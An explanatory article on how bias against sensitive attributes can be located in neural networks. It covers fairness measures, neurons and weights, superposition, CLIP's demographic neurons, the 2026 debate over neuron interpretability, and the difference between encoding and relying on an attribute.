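# Where bias sits inside a neural network: neurons, weights and reliance on sensitive attributes

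## What counts as bias, and the parts of a network it could sit in

A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a job application or a photograph, into a score. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs fit the examples, and those numbers determine how it scores an input. A network trained this way can treat people differently by race, sex or age even though no programmer wrote a rule telling it to. Finding out why requires deciding what would count as bias in those numbers and then searching for it.

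*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, found unequal outcomes in about 4.2 million real job applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Between 2018 and 2022, the vendor pymetrics screened all the applications by scoring how applicants played online games, which carry no overt demographic information. Across all positions together, its models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a difference too small to draw scrutiny under US guidelines. When positions were analysed separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed what the guidelines call adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. The study covers only outcomes, and its records do not show what inside the models produced the difference. The models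 are classifiers, but not necessarily neural networks.

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which a decision should usually not depend. In law it is often called a "protected attribute". Bias is a systematic difference in a model's outputs tied to a sensitive attribute. This definition covers differences in either direction, whether or not they are unjust.

Deleting a sensitive attribute from the inputs may not remove the bias, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives ZIP codes and surnames as proxies for race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers, who have more accidents, tend to prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively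 than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them even though it never records race. In the linear version of this example, adding race as an input removes the unfairness, because the model can then correct for the part of car colour that race explains.

### Two measures that can disagree

Demographic parity compares groups. Write $A$ for the attribute and $\hat{Y}=1$ for a positive decision such as "recommend". Parity holds when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate:

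$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

In practice, people often divide the lower rate by the higher one and accept any ratio above 0.8. US employment guidelines use this threshold, known as the "four-fifths rule". Adverse impact requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. In the pooled pymetrics data, the ratio for Black and White applicants is 52.5/58.3, or about 0.90.

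The counterfactual gap compares two versions of one case. Take an input $x$, change only the attribute to get $x'$, and measure how far the output $f$ moves:

$$|f(x) - f(x')|$$

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) applied this measure to classifiers that flag toxic comments. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, so changing one word produced a gap of 0.96. For yes-or-no decisions, the average gap is the share of people whose decision flips, which the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls the Unfairness Score.

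Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for work. Under an experience rule, the model recommends everyone with five years' experience, which 60 of the men and 30 of the women have. For a sorting rule, suppose half of each sex apply for a warehouse job and half for a finance job. The model then recommends all the women for the warehouse and all the men for finance.

| Rule | Men recommended | Women recommended | Ratio of rates | Decisions that flip when only the stated sex changes |
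|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 | 0 of 200 |
| Sorting | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 | 200 of 200 |

The experience rule fails parity badly but has a counterfactual gap of zero, while the sorting rule satisfies parity exactly even though every decision depends on sex. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a plain-language summary of the pymetrics study, uses a similar warehouse-and-finance example to explain how pooled figures can hide bias in particular jobs.

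But "change only the attribute" can mean different things. Garg and colleagues change a word in a text. Kusner and colleagues ask what the model would have predicted for the same person if they had belonged to the other group and everything the attribute causes had changed too. If the women in the example have less experience because employers turned them away, changing an applicant's sex in this sense also changes her years of experience, and the experience rule no longer counts as unbiased. Answering this question requires a causal model of how the attribute affects a person's life, and data can never fully check such a model.

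Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows how much counterfactual fairness depends on that causal model. A predictor can grade each person relative to their own group by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the grades have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Whether a person would have received the same grade in the other group, as counterfactual fairness requires, depends on how that person's two possible scores correlate, and nobody observes both. Silva wrote the note to rebut a published claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Research on the insides of networks mostly uses the simpler word swap, which anyone can run.

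Even the results of a word swap need careful interpretation. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White, and asked whether to call the candidate back. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, called back only the candidate with the White name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The net difference is 2.12 percentage points, but the answer changed in 5.8% of pairs. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the net figure, and some may reflect the particular name more than the race it signals. The direction of the bias also varies between models. Every model in the study released from 2024 on showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black names.

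Which gender a model favours can also depend on what it is asked for. On callbacks, ten of the 13 models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender favoured women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, each in two recruiter roles, to estimate salaries for matched résumés. The male version got the higher average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The comparison is loose because the two studies used partly different models and different cues. The résumés in the salary study also carried stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers held those descriptions fixed, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Anyone looking for the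 source of bias inside a network therefore has to specify which output and which cue they mean.

A model can also respond differently to two versions of a sentence without being at fault. A model that continues "Maria lost" with "her keys" has used the gender that the name suggests, and most readers would want it to. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for cases where the two versions should get different outputs. Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People use only the first as an insult, so forcing a toxicity classifier to score them alike could hurt the group this was meant to protect. This matters for any attempt at repair, because the model may use the same internal information about gender for both the pronoun and the salary estimate.

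### Neurons, weights and the readout

The simplest networks arrange their computation in layers. The inputs are numbers: years of experience, or the brightness of each pixel. A neuron takes the numbers $x_i$ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds them up together with a constant $b$, and passes the total through a nonlinear function $\phi$:

$$h = \phi\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

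A common choice of $\phi$ replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects another. Textbooks call the constant $b$ the neuron's "bias", but this sense of the word is unrelated to unfairness, so "offset" is a clearer name. The outputs of one layer, called activations, become the inputs of the next.

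The activations of the last layer before the output form the last hidden representation, a list of numbers $h_1, h_2, \dots$ that is all the network has left of the input when it produces its answer. The readout is the final set of weights, $v_1, v_2, \dots$, which turns that list into a score:

$$s = \sum_j v_j h_j + c$$

with $c$ another offset. A neuron with a readout weight of zero has no direct effect on the score, whatever information its activation carries.

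Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers, its embedding. From there on, every token position has its own running list, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer computes something from the current stream and adds the result back in. In the notation of *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), slightly condensed, layer $i$ updates the stream $r$ at one position like this:

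$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + \sum_k \text{Attn}^{(i,k)} + \text{MLP}^{(i)}$$

The terms in the sum come from attention heads, the components that move information between positions. In a text that begins "Maria said that", information about the name starts out in the stream above "Maria". To affect the next word, which might well be "she", it has to reach the stream above "that", and in a transformer only attention heads can carry it there. A head computes how much to draw on each earlier position and separately determines what to copy from there.

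The last term comes from a block of ordinary neurons called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). These neurons follow the formula above, take the stream as input, and process each position separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) attributes most feature extraction to them, where features are the properties of the input that a network represents internally. After the last layer, a readout called the unembedding converts the final stream into a score for every possible next token.

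Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split the final score, up to a rescaling step, into direct contributions from the embedding, each head and each MLP neuron, and look for bias in each. For example, a gendered prediction could start in the embedding of a name, pass through a few heads, get stronger in some MLP neurons and affect the output through the readout weights. "Where the bias sits" could refer to any of these parts or to the whole route.

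The residual stream also contains information that no single unit holds. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The architecture therefore doesn't favour individual coordinates over other directions, and a property such as gender may correspond to a direction, which is a fixed combination of many coordinates. In MLP layers, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually, which gives some reason to hope that single neurons are meaningful but doesn't guarantee it.

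### Two tools and three questions

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's frozen activations to test whether an attribute can be read from them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built several for an open chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B. They generated thousands of conversations in which a language model played a user of known age, gender, education or social class, and recorded the 5,120 numbers in the chatbot's residual stream at the end of each conversation. They then trained each probe to predict the user's label from a weighted sum of those numbers. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% of the time for gender and 96% to 98% of the time for the other three attributes.

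Such figures need a baseline. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports probes that detected gender-associated wording with over 96% accuracy, while probes for the gender of the name signed under the same messages reached at most 72%, where guessing gives 50%. Wording can also reveal an attribute before any network has processed it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input reach alone. Garg revisited four well-known probing studies, including one on the demographics of chatbot users, and found that the text alone largely explains some of the results.

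An ablation switches off or replaces part of a network to see what changes in the output. Suppose a résumé-scoring network scores male versions of matched résumés 4 points higher than female versions. A researcher fixes one neuron's activation at its average over all résumés, so that it no longer varies with the applicant, then reruns the same pairs. If the difference falls to 1 point, most of it depended on that neuron, at least on those résumés. If it stays at 4, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other neurons may supply the same information. The researcher also has to check whether the ablation made the network worse in other ways, since the neuron may also have helped it score résumés accurately.

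Three questions about a sensitive attribute need separate answers: whether the network contains information about it, whether the output depends on that information, and whether anyone can locate the responsible part and change it. A probe gives evidence about whether the information is present, but this does not establish that the output depends on it. For example, networks can identify a patient's sex from retina images, which Du and colleagues note even ophthalmologists cannot do, but this alone does not show whether a diagnosis uses that information.

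Chen and colleagues then tested whether the chatbot's answers depended on the directions their probes had found. They pushed its residual stream along a probe's direction while it answered 30 questions per attribute, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers shifted to match. Some shifts are harmless, such as a change in advice on styling hair for a formal event. Others are harder to excuse. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but after a push toward low social class it said there were no direct ones. The pushes were strong, so the test shows that the output can depend on these directions, but is weaker evidence of how much it does in an ordinary conversation. The team also compared two sets of probes. The set that predicted gender more accurately (94% versus 91%) was less effective at changing the answers, succeeding on 80% of the gender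 questions versus 93% for the other set.

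## A neuron as a weighted mixture of earlier features

Beyond a network's first layer, a neuron's inputs are the activations of other neurons, and many of those track something recognisable, such as a wheel in a photograph. Write $f_1, \dots, f_n$ for the strengths of these earlier features. A neuron one layer up computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n + \text{offset})$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative totals with zero. A feature with a positive weight pushes the neuron towards firing, and a feature with a negative weight holds it back.

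Transformers need one more step, because a single coordinate of the residual stream may mean nothing by itself. Suppose each feature has its own direction $d_k$, so that the stream is the sum $r = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$ A neuron with the list of weights $u$ then computes

$$u \cdot r = (u \cdot d_1) f_1 + (u \cdot d_2) f_2 + \dots$$

This is the same weighted sum, with $u \cdot d_k$ as the neuron's effective weight on feature $k$. A neuron whose weights line up with a direction for gender will respond to gender even if no coordinate of the stream represents it. The derivation assumes that features are directions, which may not be true of every feature.

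### A neuron that needs two things at once

Take an invented neuron in a language model that combines two features:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(1.0 \times \text{medical setting} + 0.8 \times \text{female reference} - 1.0)$$

Let each feature be 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent.

| Text | Medical setting | Female reference | Total before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He parked the car | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
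| She parked the car | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| He checked the patient's chart | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| She checked the patient's chart | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The neuron fires only for the last text, so an accurate label would be "woman in a medical setting". "Gender neuron" is wrong because the neuron does not fire for a woman parking a car, and its failure to fire for a man reading a chart rules out "occupation neuron".

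This label would be easy to get wrong. A researcher who tested the neuron only on hospital notes would see it fire for every woman and no man, and would call it a gender neuron. Another who tested it only on texts about women would see it fire whenever the setting was medical, and might call it a medical neuron. A probe that predicted "female" when the neuron fired and "male" when it didn't would be right on three of the four texts in the table. It would always be right on the medical texts but do no better than chance on the parking texts.

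The offset affects when the neuron fires, just as the weights do. If it were −0.5 instead of −1.0, the medical setting alone would give an activation of 0.5 and the female reference alone 0.3, so the neuron would respond to either one. Stronger features can also make the neuron fire. If "medical setting" reached 1.5 in a very clinical text, the original neuron would have an activation of 0.5 even without a female reference. The neuron's responding only when both features are present therefore depends on both staying between 0 and 1, which real networks don't guarantee.

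Swapping "he" for "she" changes this neuron's activation by 0.8 in the medical text and not at all in the other. Any bias that passes through the neuron would show up only in medical contexts, so a test on general text could miss it. Whether there is any bias depends on the neuron's outgoing weights. The neuron might help the model predict "maternity ward", or it might help the model predict that the person with the chart is a nurse rather than a doctor.

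### Related parts, conjunctions and unrelated things

All neurons use the same arithmetic, but the features they add together can be related in quite different ways. The classic examples come from image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the weights of InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. One of the network's neurons detects cars by combining features from earlier layers that respond to wheels in the lower part of the image patch it covers and to car windows in the upper part. This is composition, where the inputs represent parts of an object and the output represents the whole.

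Some neurons combine earlier features in a pattern orderly enough for a person to rebuild. In InceptionV1, families of neurons detect curves, with each neuron responding to a different angle. A curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors at a similar angle, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors at opposing angles. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their explanation of how it worked, and the result closely imitated the original.

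The medical neuron is a conjunction that picks out cases where hospitals and women occur together. The two are not parts of a larger object, and each often occurs without the other. Olah and colleagues found circuits, meaning small groups of neurons and the weights between them, that carry out logical operations on visual features, including AND and OR. In one circuit, separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron fires for either. A conjunction is a natural place for a sensitive attribute to do harm, because it lets the network treat the attribute differently depending on context.

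Packing puts unrelated things into one neuron. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. The best-known case is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers tested whether these share some visual detail, such as eyes that resemble headlights, using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until the neuron fires strongly. The resulting images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

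Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible pairs of meanings. If one meaning of the first neuron is "woman" and one meaning of the second is "low salary", a large weight might reflect a link between those two meanings, or between one of the other 24 pairs.

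### Superposition

In the layer after the car detector, the researchers did not find another clean car neuron. The car feature seemed to be spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The researchers called this packing "superposition" and suggested that it saves neurons, and that a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs because the two seldom appear in the same picture.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a general hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition* and built small networks in which they could observe it. An $n$-dimensional space can have only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If features can overlap slightly, a network can therefore represent more of them than it has neurons.

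Their toy network squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

With five features and only two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three when the features were always active. When the features were mostly absent, it began to represent extra ones along overlapping directions.

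For example, a network can store two features in a single dimension by giving the first a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, with no offset, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. It recovers the first as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first is present, $h = 1$ and the network correctly recovers (1, 0). If only the second is present, $h = -1$ and it correctly recovers (0, 1). If both are present, $h = 0$ and it loses both. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear together in one input in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks arranged features in opposite pairs like this one as the features became rarer.

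Overlapping features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. In principle, a reference to a woman could weakly activate a feature unrelated to gender, producing a bias that no stereotype in the training data would explain. The toy networks learned from synthetic data and offer no evidence that this happens in practice. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

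Superposition and polysemanticity are also different, as the title of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* indicates. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Polysemanticity means that an individual neuron responds to several features, which can happen without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the first neuron carries $f_1 + f_2$ while the second carries $f_1 - f_2$. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has a dimension for each feature. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not show that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

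### Demographic associations in CLIP

Researchers have also found neurons that respond to sensitive attributes. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a system OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. They focused on the last convolutional layer of its vision side and found neurons there that respond to highly abstract subjects. A "Spider-Man" neuron fired for photographs of the costumed hero, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider".

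Some neurons tracked gender and age. The gender neurons responded both to people who presented as that gender and to concepts associated with it. Ethnicity mostly had no neurons of its own and appeared instead in "region neurons", which made up roughly 4% of the total. These responded to a place's city names, architecture, clothing and script, and to the faces of its most common ethnic group. Only about 4% of the region neurons were for Africa, which has about 15% of the world's people, while some Western countries had neurons for particular sub-regions.

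Goh and colleagues examined one Africa neuron by labelling more than 400 images without seeing how strongly each had activated it. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but the much more common medium-strength activations were mostly related to ethnicity. Anyone who looked only at the top examples would have called it a country neuron and missed its response to people's appearance.

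Other neurons linked a group to a charged topic. An immigration neuron responded to Latin America. Another neuron fired for images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also for "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". This link also appeared beyond that neuron when the researchers compared CLIP's activations for pictures of single words. Among the words they observed that did not contain "terror", "Muslims" was the closest to "Terrorist". In its summary of the work, OpenAI also described a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

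These neurons don't fit neatly under composition, conjunction or packing. Islam is not a part of terrorism, and the neuron can respond to either one alone. But the grouping is not arbitrary, as it is with cats and cars. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and if a neuron groups things that tend to appear together in those captions, its mixture of features will reproduce the stereotypes in them.

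Knowing what activates a neuron isn't enough to know how the network uses it. Goh and colleagues called the sensitive neurons a warning sign but said they don't necessarily make a network prejudiced. A "toxic" neuron, for example, might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. The demographic findings mainly concern what activates the neurons. Finding out how CLIP uses the terrorism neuron would take a different experiment, such as switching it off to see which classifications change.

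In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, the researchers judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with understandable parts, and 6% not yet understood. The polysemantic neurons often had meanings that seemed suspiciously related. One, for example, responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

### Does mixing rule out a biased neuron?

One could argue from results like these that, because neurons mix features, no neuron has a single meaning, and so nobody can assign bias to a single neuron.

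Neurons mix features almost by definition, since each neuron adds up many inputs. How much they mix depends on the size of the weights. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues could explain the large weights but did not understand the role of many small ones. That may be good enough for understanding curves, but it is less reassuring for bias. The gaps that researchers measure in hiring tests are often only one to three percentage points, and a small weight on a sensitive attribute could be enough to cause them.

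A neuron that mixes earlier features can still have a single meaning. The car detector combines wheels and windows, and it represents cars. The medical neuron combines two features and can be described exactly. A neuron loses its single meaning only when the network packs unrelated features into it, so the argument that mixed neurons have no single meaning depends on how much of this packing occurs in the networks people use.

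For several years, most researchers assumed that individual neurons mixed many features. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a 2023 Anthropic study scored the interpretability of neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Much of the field stopped studying neurons directly and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

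### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged that consensus in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons to trace circuits in language models. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped write both *Zoom In* and the CLIP study, challenged the consensus more sharply in October.

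His figures refer to "poles", a term that needs explaining. Many current language models use neurons that multiply two weighted sums:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot r) \times (p \cdot r)$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate that is nearly shut when $g \cdot r$ is strongly negative. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can fire positively or negatively, and each sign, or pole, may have its own function. Negative values were informative even in CLIP, where images connected with Black rights and gay rights pushed the total inside a Donald Trump neuron three to six standard deviations below zero. A ReLU sets a negative total like that to zero, but a gated neuron can pass it on.

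Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

He also thinks that he and his colleagues misread the original evidence. He now says that in the circuit they used to introduce superposition, no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture and to weak tools. When he retrained the network with more modern design choices, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network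 had several for particular kinds, but they did not combine unrelated things in one neuron.

He explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to new inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the final set of inputs looks random even though each step was reasonable.

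If this is right, it helps anyone trying to interpret a network, but it does not make the network fair. A neuron that responds to "terrorism" can come to respond to "Islam" in the same way, by small steps, through text in which the two appear together. An auditor who treats small, related extensions as part of a neuron's single function could find nothing wrong with that neuron.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, made more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks ("experts"). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one type of role, or one that far outweighed the rest, though the researchers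 say some are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied, then tested whether the descriptions were useful. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

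The 2.9% figure is an average over all kinds of text, so it is limited evidence about bias. A model could lose or keep a two-point gap between male and female applicants without visibly changing that average. A method that keeps only the strongest activations could also discard responses that matter for bias. CLIP's Africa neuron, for example, responded to ethnicity mostly at medium strength.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose in all four families of ordinary, "dense" models.

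| Model family | Smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that the 92.2% figure excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's one "shared expert", which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With those neurons included, the Goodfire procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. That is still a minority, so the correction weakens the sparsity claim but doesn't overturn it.

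In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai traced much of the neurons' apparent selectivity to the router, which assigns tokens to experts. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, the neurons there will appear selective for law regardless of what they compute. The group had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used. It also had not tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, which is about meaning, while its own results are about how many neurons a model needs.

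Counting neurons over all predictions probably overstates how much work it takes to trace a particular bias. A model may need 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions good in general, but the choice between "he" and "she" in one sentence could depend on far fewer. Nobody in this dispute counted the neurons involved in a biased output.

### What fires a neuron and what it adds

Part of the disagreement comes from looking at only one end of the neuron. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream:

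$$\text{contribution} = a \times w_{\text{out}}$$

The activation $a$ depends on the text, but $w_{\text{out}}$ is fixed, so a neuron can activate for a mix of unrelated reasons and still have a consistent effect.

The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

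This is a narrower claim than saying that neurons have one meaning, since a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs can pass their test. It may be more useful for studying bias, though. Suppose a neuron fires for nurses, for ballet and for a particular surname, and always pushes the model towards "she". An auditor could spot the potential bias from the neuron's output even though its inputs seem unrelated. A behaviour can still involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

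Researchers also dispute where superposition occurs. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and because the stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do. She also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. Her claim covers only well-trained models close to full capacity, and it rests more on reasoning than on direct measurement.

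Older evidence points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, based on individual neurons with explanations based on the directions along which its activations vary most. The directions gave more complete and more interpretable explanations. Cammarata's results suggest that newer designs have cleaner neurons, so this finding may not apply to them.

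The choice of test texts could affect all the recent results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and proposed trying stranger ones, including gibberish, system prompts and attempts to trick a model into misbehaving. The choice matters for bias because the medical neuron looks like a gender neuron on one set of texts and an occupation neuron on another.

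### What the answer would change for bias

The 2026 studies are relevant to how hard bias would be to find and how trying to remove it would affect the rest of the network, though none of them measured bias.

Bias can be assigned to a neuron even when the neuron has no single meaning, because bias is a difference in outputs, and a neuron can cause one whatever else it responds to. If switching off a neuron that responds to cats, cars and women removed the gap between male and female applicants, most of that gap would have depended on that neuron. Switching it off to fix the bias might also make the network worse at recognising cats and cars.

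Bias can also be hard to locate when every neuron has a clear meaning. Suppose a network scores men's résumés 4 points above matching résumés from women, with the difference spread evenly over 1,000 such neurons. Each neuron contributes only 0.004 points, so a researcher who switched them off one at a time would find nothing worth reporting and would have to treat them as a group. Some information may have no neuron of its own. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one.

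On Cammarata's view, an auditor can begin by searching neuron descriptions for sensitive attributes, then follow the weights into and out of the matching neurons. If packing is common, that search will miss neurons whose descriptions leave out a sensitive meaning and give only another one, and single neurons will be poor targets for repair. On Linsefors's view, information about gender might overlap with other features in the residual stream, where an auditor would have to look for directions, but the neurons that respond to it could still be readable one by one.

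Searching neuron descriptions for a sensitive attribute will miss any neuron whose description leaves that attribute out, and such a description can still score well. Suppose an AI agent describes the medical neuron as "fires on medical text" without mentioning the woman. If 5% of random passages are medical, a judge using that description would correctly identify every passage that makes the neuron fire and would be wrong on at most 5% of the random ones. With equal numbers of each, the judge's accuracy would be at least 97%. On the two sentences about the patient's chart, the judge would predict that the neuron fires both times and would be right about only one. To find out whether a neuron's description is missing a sensitive attribute, a researcher has to run the neuron on pairs of texts that differ only in that attribute.

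## Information that is present versus information that is used

Matched pairs can show that a neuron, or a whole layer, responds to a sensitive attribute, but not that the network's output depends on that response. Many researchers who warn of bias inside a network have measured only whether the information is present, so it helps to define exactly what "present" and "used" mean.

Encoding is the presence of information about an attribute in a network's activations. Write $h$ for the activations of one layer and $A$ for the attribute, and suppose the data contain two groups of equal size. The layer encodes $A$ if some function $g$ of the activations can tell which group new people belong to better than chance:

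$$P(g(h) = A) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A probe is an attempt to find such a $g$, usually a weighted sum.

Reliance is causal dependence of the output on the encoded attribute. Write $s(h)$ for the score that the rest of the network computes from the layer, and $h'$ for the same activations with only the information about $A$ changed. The output relies on $A$ if

$$s(h') \neq s(h)$$

A network can't rely on information it doesn't encode, so a search for reliance can reasonably start with a probe. Establishing reliance, however, requires an intervention that changes only the information about the attribute, which is hard without a list of which activations encode which information.

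### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

Proxies, such as a surname or a college that hints at race, let a network encode an attribute that is not among its inputs. No single proxy has to be strong. Suppose a résumé contains 25 independent clues to the writer's sex, such as a sport or a choice of verb, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority of the clues would be right about 85% of the time, and deleting four of them would only lower this to about 83%. A neuron's weighted sum can combine weak clues in this way, although real clues overlap, so each additional one contributes less.

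A résumé can still reveal a candidate's gender after direct references to it are removed. *Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, describes an experiment in which six language models wrote 35,280 résumés across 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The prompts assigned each candidate's gender at random. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy. Because the assignment was random, the differences it detected came from how the language models wrote the résumés, not from real differences between men's and women's careers.

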